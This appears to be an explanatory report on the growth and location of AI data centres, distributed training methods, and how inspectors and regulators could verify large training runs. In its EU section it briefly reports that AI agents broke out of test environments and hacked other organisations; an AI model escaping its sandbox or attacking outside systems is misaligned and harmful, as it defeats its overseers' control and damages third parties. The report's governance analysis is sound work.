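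It would also have had to keep switching sites, because a different data centre became the largest seven times between August 2024 and May 2026. New Carlisle took the lead three times.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. A regulator that looked for large AI sites by their electricity use would need to keep lowering its cutoff to catch sites with the same amount of compute.

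The largest site's share of the world total may fall for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, Colossus 2 at its present size would have less than 2 per cent of it by October 2027. Epoch AI expected two much larger sites soon after, with 3.5 million H100e in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. Either would bring the largest site's share back to about 3 per cent.

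Construction schedules often slip, though. In the same forecast, Prometheus was due to reach a million H100e in October 2026, but in late November Epoch AI still estimated it at 770,000. Abilene reached a million by November, as forecast.

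## What draws AI chips to one site, and what spreads them out?

Chips that train the same model have to combine their results every few seconds, and they do this fastest when they are close together. But a site that holds them all needs more electricity than most places can provide. Developers can build one large campus wherever they find enough power, or link several smaller campuses.

### Why the chips have to keep in step

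A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change every parameter so that the model predicts the text slightly better.

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes how developers divide this work. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so they spread each copy of it over many chips. They also run several copies, called replicas, and give each one a different part of the batch. At the end of every step, the replicas exchange the changes they have calculated and all apply the same update, because otherwise they would become different models. No replica can begin the next step until this exchange has finished.

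Chips that share one replica need to be closest together, because they exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a description of the company's Fairwater data centres, calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck". Microsoft packs up to 72 chips into a rack and puts the racks on two floors, which shortens the cables between them. Different replicas exchange data only once a step, so they can be in different buildings or states if the link between them is fast enough.

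### Moving two terabytes

Suppose two sites each hold a replica of a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each update comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. The time an exchange takes is roughly:

exchange time = size of update ÷ speed of link + delay due to distance

The table leaves out the delay for now. It is based on an assumed run of 1.8 million steps, each taking 5 seconds of computing. Both figures come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which works through an imaginary 100-day run.

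| Speed of link | Time per exchange | Share of time the chips wait | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second (Gb/s) | 40 seconds | 89% | 2.3 years |
| 100 terabits a second (Tb/s) | 0.16 seconds | 3% | 3.3 days |

The slower link would be useless for this purpose, although it is very fast by ordinary standards. It has half the capacity that a single chip at Microsoft's Fairwater has for communicating with other chips. The faster link has half the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Developers can reduce the waiting by sending part of an update while the chips calculate the rest.

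The distance between sites adds little time to a training run. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds 5 microseconds of delay. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. Waiting for one round trip at every step would add less than six hours to a run of 1.8 million steps.

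The delay would matter much more if a single replica were split between Wisconsin and Atlanta. Large models calculate in layers, each using the results of the last. If the two sites shared the work of every layer in an 80-layer model, they would have to exchange results at least 160 times per step, because each step runs forward through the layers and then back. That would add 0.9 seconds to a 5-second step, even on a link with unlimited capacity.

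Equipment along the route also adds some delay. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil says these small delays add up over long distances. But Epoch AI estimates that switches add only about 28 microseconds per site, which is negligible unless a training run uses thousands of sites.

### A training run on 23 sites

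Epoch AI applied this kind of calculation to a training run far larger than any so far. It imagined 3.7 million chips drawing 10 GW at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so the links would need to carry 6,000 Tb/s. Each exchange would then take about 0.22 seconds, and the 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site.

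The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the buildings and racks of chips. Much of the network's cost is digging. Burying a cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, while enough fibre for 6,000 Tb/s costs $6,700. At these prices, a new cable trench between Wisconsin and Atlanta would cost about $60 million.

This is only a calculation, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular power plants could spare so much capacity. It also lists reasons to prefer a single campus: a network of sites has more parts that can fail and needs more complicated software, and a future training method might need more communication than long links can carry. But the cost of fibre is clearly not the reason to keep chips at one site.

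### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also reduce the amount of data they send. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a widely used way to do this. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Every site starts with the same model and trains its own replica for a set number of steps, H, without contacting the others. Each then calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model:

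new model = old model + adjusted average of the sites' movements

The adjustment includes momentum, which carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds. The sites then copy the new model and begin again.

If H is 500, the two sites in the earlier example exchange 2 terabytes after every 2,500 seconds of computing. Even with the 400 Gb/s link, the chips would then wait less than 2 per cent of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces throughout the round. Spread evenly over 2,500 seconds, the same 2 terabytes would need only 6.4 Gb/s.

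However, the replicas drift apart between exchanges, which can make the averaged model worse. Researchers often measure a model's quality by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. In the 2023 experiments, a model with 150 million parameters trained by eight workers with H = 500 reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30, so in this case the drift did not make the model worse. But Douillard and colleagues also found that raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

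*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) found a similar loss of model quality with two sites. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 34.13 when the sites exchanged data at every step, 35.35 when they did so every 128 steps and 36.37 when they did so every 512. With four sites, however, exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging at every step.

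These were small models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested whether exchanges every 30 steps harm larger models more. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. With eight replicas, loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, loss with two replicas was 0.19 per cent lower than in ordinary training, and with four it was 0.29 per cent higher. Larger models therefore seem to tolerate rare exchanges better, while adding replicas makes the result worse.

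Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed between sites to train a model with 405 billion parameters, with each step taking 26 seconds. To keep the chips computing 90 per cent of the time, the sites would need 268 Gb/s if they exchanged updates at every step, or 16 Gb/s if they exchanged them every 100 steps. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes another low-communication method for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

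### Results from 2026

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site still has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google method that removes this requirement. Each group of chips sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

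The team then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the links ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The team's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. The result is stronger evidence that training can work over modest links than it is for the 20-fold speedup.

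Decoupling also limits the damage when chips fail. If each of 1.2 million chips failed once a year on average, one would fail about every 26 seconds. In the team's simulation of such a system, conventional training did useful work 58 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips, compared with 88 per cent for training split into eight decoupled groups. This is a reason to divide a very large run into groups, but the groups could all be on one campus.

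In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in these experiments, with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, each with at least eight chips. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were working about 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters, the figure was about 82.1 per cent.

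Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional cluster. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6 per cent against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models had different training data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of distance. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind the best models of 2026.

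Covenant-72B also took little computation to train, about 5 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six per parameter for each token of text. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, a thousand times as much.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers that exchanged data every 1,000 steps. Communication took only 6 per cent of the time, but the model performed worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2. The paper concludes that the method's present value is "operational rather than competitive", because it lets researchers combine computing time they could not otherwise use together.

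### What Google and Microsoft have built

Google has trained leading models in several data centres without reducing the number of times that groups of chips exchange updates. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, says that Gemini Ultra was trained on chips in multiple data centres. Google kept each copy of the model within a group of up to 4,096 chips and used its own network to exchange updates between groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips across multiple data centres.

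*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gemini 2.5 run made effective progress 93 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the first Gemini at a smaller scale. The measure counts time lost to errors and failures, which become more common as the number of chips grows, so the drop does not show how much distance between sites slows training.

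These reports leave it unclear how far apart a company can put its chips. According to Transformer, Google did not make clear how many sites it used for the first Gemini or how far apart they were. Epoch AI describes the data centres used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings, which Epoch's own database might count as one site. Nvidia's test is a better guide to long distances. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

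Microsoft is building for such distances. It says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, so it has connected its Fairwater sites with a dedicated fibre network. It added more than 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". He is describing the network's purpose and does not say how efficiently a model trains on it. But Microsoft would have little reason to build the network if it expected every training run to fit on one campus.

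### Work that needs less communication

Much of the work AI chips do requires fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training, the kind of training described so far. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. Transformer reports that this stage needs fewer updates between chips, and Epoch AI says that generating the attempts is easier to divide than pre-training.

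Separate copies of the model can make the attempts at different sites. An attempt 10,000 words long takes up about 60 kilobytes, so a million take up 60 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of the trillion-parameter model's 2 terabytes. The sites also need new copies of the model as it improves, but they can keep using the old one while the new one arrives if the developer accepts slightly outdated attempts. It is uncertain how far developers will spread this training across sites. Erdil told Transformer that researchers understand it less well than pre-training.

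Inference ties chips to one place even less. Each rack at Fairwater has more than 14 terabytes of shared memory, enough to hold a 2-terabyte model, so one rack can answer a request on its own. The chips don't need to be near users either. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km from Texas to Tokyo, while the model takes about 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Driverless cars and some video games need faster responses, but most uses of a language model do not.

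Inference already takes up a large share of AI compute, so much of the world's capacity could be in smaller data centres without losing efficiency. Companies still put inference on large campuses, partly because the same chips can switch between inference and training. Microsoft designed Fairwater for this flexibility.

### Finding a gigawatt

Epoch AI considers power the main influence on where companies build AI data centres. It expected those in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5 per cent of average American power generation, but 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Within the United States, developers favour Texas and other parts of the South and Midwest, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

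Even there, a single place can supply only a limited amount of power. The most spare capacity Epoch AI found at any American gas plant was about 800 MW, at Rock Springs in Maryland. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". The most powerful long-distance lines in the country carry 6 to 7 GW. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030, so by then a developer may have to choose between adding power lines and splitting a run across several sites.

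Utilities have their own reasons to prefer smaller customers. They have to invest in lines and substations years in advance, and they risk losing that money if an AI company goes bankrupt or needs less power than it expected. A 200 MW customer is easier to replace than a 5 GW customer.

Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates a construction time of about two years for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and SpaceXAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The wait for a connection can therefore determine when a site opens. Flexible demand may help, since one study that Epoch AI cites found 76 GW of spare capacity on the American grid for data centres willing to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year.

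Some developers generate their own electricity on site while they wait for a grid connection. The Abilene campus, for example, was to start with gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Large gas plants need a pipeline, however, which limits where these developers can build. Before the end of 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Microsoft instead chose a site in Atlanta with a very reliable grid supply so that it could do without on-site generation for its AI chips.

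A single campus needs approval from only one set of local authorities and avoids the permits a network of sites would need to lay fibre between them. Air-quality rules also limit what a developer can burn. Running 1 GW of diesel generators could reach the threshold for major federal permitting in a few hours, so companies use diesel mainly as a backup. Land is less of a constraint. The Abilene campus covers 875 acres for a planned 1.2 GW. At the same density, a 10 GW campus would need about 30 square kilometres, which is large but possible in West Texas.

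Epoch AI's figures for the 10 GW run work out to about $24 billion per gigawatt, including $15 billion for racks of chips. Its estimate for Abilene, $32 billion for 1.2 GW, works out to about $27 billion per gigawatt. If chips stay useful for five years, those in a finished 1 GW campus with no electricity would lose about $8 million in value every day, so developers have a strong reason to pay more for power that is available sooner.

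In late 2025 Epoch AI expected most large training runs to stay at single sites for the next two years, because campuses were growing fast enough to hold them. For runs above 10 GW, it expected companies to link sites ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of ten one-gigawatt blocks. The campuses would still be very large, but none would hold the whole run.

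### The same forces in cotton

| | Water mills | Steam mills in towns | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | At a fall of water | From coal, which owners could bring by canal | From a strong grid connection or a gas pipeline |
| Workers | Owners often had to house them | Plenty nearby | Few after construction |
| What kept machines together | A turning shaft | A turning shaft | Constant exchanges between chips |
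| What joined one site to others | Roads and canals | Nearby suppliers, warehouses and customers | Optical fibre |
| Cost of starting | A weir, a wheel and often a village | An engine, or rent for a room with power | About $25 billion per gigawatt |

Data centres resemble water mills more than steam mills in where they are built. Abilene had about 3,000 construction workers on site in July 2025, but a finished data centre needs far fewer people, so its owner can follow the power to a place where few people live without building a village for a permanent workforce. Manufacturers chose Glasgow over Robert Thom's unused waterfalls at Greenock. An AI developer offered the modern equivalent, a gigawatt of cheap power in a small town, would have much less reason to refuse.

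On-site gas turbines are similar to the steam engines that mill owners installed beside their water wheels, because both let an owner add power without waiting for others to agree. The reservoirs proposed for the Irwell needed the cooperation of many manufacturers, just as a large grid connection needs a utility to build lines and substations. But a mill could run on a few cartloads of coal a day, while a gigawatt of gas turbines needs a major pipeline.

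Cotton mills and AI data centres differ most in what brought production together. A Manchester spinner gained from having other firms nearby. An AI developer gains most from connecting its own chips, which fibre can do over hundreds of miles, and gains little from being next to a rival's data centre. Rival data centres do sometimes cluster, as in New Albany, but a shared need for power and suitable land could explain that even if being close together brings no benefit.

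Each new mill in Manchester helped to attract the next, but a new data centre uses up local power and adds few workers for the next developer to hire. It makes the place more attractive mainly if it leads a utility to build a power line or substation with spare capacity.

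## What can an inspector learn about a training run at a data centre?

Anyone with satellite images can find a very large AI data centre and estimate its compute, but it is much harder to learn from outside what the chips are doing. Most of the evidence for that is in the records of the company that owns the chips, the company that rents them, or both. Having few sites makes the buildings easier to find but does not give an inspector access to these records. One training run can also be a small part of the work at a very large site.

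To oversee a training run, an inspector would have to find the site, estimate its capacity and learn who uses it. The inspector would then need to tell training from inference, measure the compute one run used and find out what the finished model can do.

### Two days at Colossus 2

If a whole site works on one training run, the run takes:

days = training compute ÷ (H100e × 10^15 × utilisation × 86,400)

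An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips sustain. The table below uses 40 per cent. A day has 86,400 seconds.

The 2023 US order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations.

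| Site | H100e | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,480,000 | 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 3.6 days | 36 days | 6 months |
| A smaller site | 29,000 | 10 days | 100 days | 16 months |

With 8-bit numbers, these times would roughly halve.

Colossus 2 could complete about 187 training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, so one run would use about half of 1 per cent of its annual capacity. SpaceXAI could also do the run on a tenth of the chips over 20 days and use the rest for something else. An inspector can learn from the size of the site only that a run above the threshold could have happened there.

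An inspector who visited once a month on a random day would have about one chance in 15 of arriving during a two-day run. The factory inspector Leonard Horner had better odds of finding a child at work illegally, because the child was usually at the same machine the next day and the next month. An AI inspector would depend much more on records made during the run.

The smaller site in the table would need about 25 MW of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, or about 60 MW with chips as efficient as Horinger's. Epoch AI's list of 99 sites probably leaves out many data centres of that size, so a regulator that watched only the listed sites could miss a run of 10^26 operations. It would be less likely to miss a run as large as Grok 4's, which would occupy the smaller site for 16 months.

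### Finding the building and counting the chips

Concentrating computing in a few sites helps inspectors most in finding the sites, because a campus that draws a gigawatt is hard to overlook. Estimates of capacity are rougher. If an estimate of Colossus 2's compute were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the two-day run would take between 1.4 and 2.8 days, but that error matters little when nobody outside knows whether the run took place.

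An owner can give a better answer from its own inventory of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states could check one another's compliance with rules on AI, and it treats satellite images and other open sources only as supplements to stronger methods. It divides the inspectors' task into checking that what operators declare is true and checking that they have declared everything. The second part covers unexplained work at known data centres and any large collection of chips missing from their declarations.

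A short list of sites helps inspectors only if it is complete. The justices of 1802 also had a list of mills, but no one was responsible for finding mills missing from it.

### Customers, contracts and bills

A data centre's owner knows who rents its chips, which outsiders often don't know. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies use this knowledge to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering and airlines keep passenger records.

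Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as record keepers, among other roles. To charge a customer, a cloud company has to know who the customer is, how many chips it used and for how long. It can also collect basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to work out whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it has used. To learn what data the customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data.

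The 2023 US executive order called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to American customers, but a new order rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

The proposal by Heim and colleagues relies more on there being few companies than on there being few buildings. They say they are concerned with the legal entity that runs data centres, not with where the data centres are. Billing records from the five hyperscalers would cover most of the world's AI compute.

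The records are most useful when the owner and the user are different companies. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle could report on OpenAI. At Prometheus, Meta is both owner and user, so no outside company could report on it. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own compute, which would close a legal gap. But the record would then come from the company under inspection, as it did when mill owners kept the registers of children's hours.

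Inspection is also harder when a developer rents chips from several owners, as OpenAI does, because each owner has only part of the record. If one training run used chips from all of them, an inspector would have to combine their records, just as the factory inspectors had to compare two firms' registers when a child worked in both firms' mills on the same day.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system that would produce two records of the same run. A developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The cloud company would check that the developer had given this notice before providing the chips. The system would apply only to large training runs at first, to spare smaller companies the burden. The Board considers it technically feasible but does not address the political difficulties.

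### Telling training from inference

Compute thresholds apply to training, so an inspector has to distinguish it from inference, which takes up much of a site's time. The same chips do both, but their power use follows different patterns. During training, it rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, a cycle that often repeats about once a second. During inference, requests start and finish at different times, so power use varies irregularly.

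In 2026, researchers tested several ways to distinguish training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current flowing to a GPU. They found training especially easy to recognise when the chip updates the model's parameters, which happens in each training step but not in inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report, such as power, memory and how busy they are. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern that training produces in the power supply of a whole data centre.

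| Study | Readings | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to a chip, 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | The chip's own readings, once a second | 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other tasks | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training, as Kimpson and colleagues report |
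| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to a whole site, at least twice a second | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

All of these methods can fail when an operator deliberately disguises the work.

Measurements also differ in how much an inspector has to trust the operator. A chip's own readings come from hardware that the operator controls. At existing data centres, an inspector could instead clamp a meter to the cable that supplies a building and secure the meter. This would give a weaker signal, because the meter combines the electricity use of everything the cable supplies.

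Fitting a probe to each of a million chips would be impractical, but an inspector could measure a sample. If a training run used a tenth of the chips at a site, a random sample of 50 would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one from the run. But with 97 per cent accuracy, the inspector should expect one or two wrong readings among the 50, so a single positive reading would be weak evidence of a training run.

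A site meter has a similar problem with false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, and there are 288 of those in a day, so a site that did only inference would set off about three alarms a day. They reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent by using a whole day's readings together. Having few sites helps here, because 99 sites would then produce about one false alarm every ten days, which a small staff could investigate.

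But the simulation assumes that one main job takes 90 per cent of the power used for AI, and that eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. (Fine-tuning is training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose.) At Colossus 2, which has several users, a run above the threshold might take a tenth of the power, and its beat would be much fainter in the total. Inspectors would probably need a meter for each building or rack.

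The method has other limits. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site with many chips, and any machine with a similar cycle could set off a false alarm. They searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Epoch AI calculates that each step of a 10 GW run would take 5 seconds, so the detector might need adjusting for the largest runs.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear, because the chips that generate a model's attempts at tasks during training are doing inference. Even if a detector correctly classifies this work as inference, an inspector could underestimate the compute used to train the model.

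### Adding up one run

Suppose a cloud company bills a customer for 100,000 H100e for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the customer could have performed 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the old US threshold. At 30 per cent, the total would be 7.8 × 10^25, well below it. The bill would be the same in both cases, so an inspector would need technical records from the cloud company or the customer's logs to tell whether the customer had crossed the threshold.

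The inspector would also have to know which jobs went into the same model. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a month's rental might cover one long run or hundreds of short ones. If a run used several sites, only the developer is certain to have the whole record.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a developer's account. The developer declares its large jobs, and inspectors repeat parts of them on secure chips of their own to see whether the results match. They also estimate how much computing the site did in total, for example from power meters, and compare:

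unexplained compute = estimated total − declared total

An undeclared training run is harder to detect at a larger site. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 would perform about 51 × 10^26 operations. An undeclared run of 10^26 operations would be only 2 per cent of that total, so inspectors would need to estimate the total with an error smaller than 2 per cent to detect it. At Horinger, the same run would be 36 per cent of the total, so even a fairly crude estimate could reveal it. Concentrating chips at one site therefore reduces inspectors' travel, but they need more accurate accounts. Separate accounts for each building or customer would reduce the problem.

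Nobody can yet produce such accurate accounts from power readings alone. Baker and colleagues list predicting the utilisation and power use of a given job on a given set of chips as an unsolved problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a related question using measurements of the electrical current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings include periods when the chip was training although the operator had declared inference. These experiments cover a single chip, while an inspector would need totals for hundreds of thousands.

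Alternatively, the chips could keep the records. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 to verify rules on large training runs by monitoring compute, and much of the later research builds on that proposal. Chips would log traces of their activity for inspectors to analyse afterwards, so an inspector would not have to be present during a two-day run, or even know about it at the time. But states would have to trust the chips' security features, and Baker and colleagues warn that some existing chips might need replacing.

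### What the model can do

An inspector can learn almost nothing about a model's abilities from the data centre where it was trained. Two runs could use the same chips for the same time and produce models with very different skills, depending on the data and training methods. Compute thresholds help officials decide which models to examine, but officials have to examine those models separately.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers find it difficult to verify many properties of their own models. Techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove to someone else how it will behave. Evaluators therefore have to give the model tasks and study its answers, for instance to find out how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

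The number of data centres makes no difference to this work. A copy of a large model can run on a single rack, so evaluators could test it far from where the developer trained it. Having few developers to deal with does help them. They need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, and they need to know that they are testing the model customers will use. Baker and colleagues include that check in their scheme because a test result from a different model would be useless.

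They also point out that proving compliance with a rule does not prove that the rule is good. An inspector might confirm that a developer used fewer operations than the limit, but the model could still be dangerous.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Any layer that worked fully could be enough to verify compliance on its own, and using several would guard against the failure of one.

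| Layer | How it would work | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Inspectors need suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters estimate total work, and secure chips check declarations | Existing sites could add them, but several technical problems remain |
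| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Has precedents and needs little preparation |
| Intelligence agencies | States gather evidence themselves | Already in use for other purposes |

The 2026 studies of sensors and chip readings show that training usually has a recognisable signature, but a system that two rival governments would both trust would require much more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus that verification through chips could work between states. Among the experts it cites, the most optimistic expected production at scale within two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

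The methods that are ready depend on people, as many of Horner's best cases did. But a technician who replaces broken chips at a data centre may not know which model is running on them. The people who know about a training run are mostly the developer's researchers and engineers, who can work in another state. An inspector hoping for a tip like the one about the Bracewells' mill would do better to make contacts near the developer's offices than in the town beside the data centre. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective such methods would be, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

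### What EU officials can demand

The EU has the broadest public powers to investigate the most capable AI models, and these powers apply mainly to companies and models. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, such as OpenAI, not the cloud company that supplies the chips. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, but since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to use formal powers when discussions are not enough.

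*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Requests for information (Future of Life Institute, *Article 91*) and for access (European Commission, *Article 92*) both go to the model's developer, so under these articles Oracle would not have to answer for a model that OpenAI trained in Abilene.

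The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force in August, lets officials request access to source code, the model's weights (another name for its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They may ask for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. "Infrastructure" is the closest item on this list to a data centre, but because the purpose is to evaluate a model, the rule seems more like a way to test it on the developer's machines than a right to tour the building where it was trained.

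The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the AI Act, separately provides for the AI Office to enter and inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. This power covers certain AI systems, including products a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it is not a general power to inspect training runs. It applies only to premises in the EU that belong to the company under investigation, and a national court may have to approve the visit.

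Most of the world's AI compute, including the five largest sites, is in the United States. Because Anthropic offers its models in the EU, the Commission could ask the company for documents about a model it had trained in Indiana, but could not use the power of entry to send inspectors to Amazon's campus there. The Commission's officials are like Horner's superintendents before 1844, who could read a mill's books but had no right to see its machines, except that the officials can also test the product.

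The limits of these powers became an issue within months. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was still assessing their replies in early December, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

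The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during internal testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree over whether the Act applies. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during research. Whether the Act applies will matter for training runs too, because a developer trains and tests a model before putting it on the market. If the exemption is broad, the Commission may be unable to investigate much of that work until the model is released.

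Staffing could also be a constraint. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people by 2030. That would be far more than the four inspectors of 1833, but the AI Office's work takes longer than a visit to a mill, and few independent experts can evaluate such models.

### The voluntary US framework

The US government has authority over far more of the sites, but its published policy concerns access to models. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, developers would consult the government on whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". Developers would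 then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Under this arrangement, the government could learn what a model can do, which is the hardest thing to learn from a data centre. Officials would not necessarily learn where the developer trained the model or how much compute the training used. A model ready for release has already finished its main training run, so the 30 days come too late for anyone to watch that run.

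It is hard to say more because the administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Even if that is right, pressure on a developer to hand over a model is different from a right to examine a cloud company's records or meter its power supply.

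### Trade secrets and stolen models

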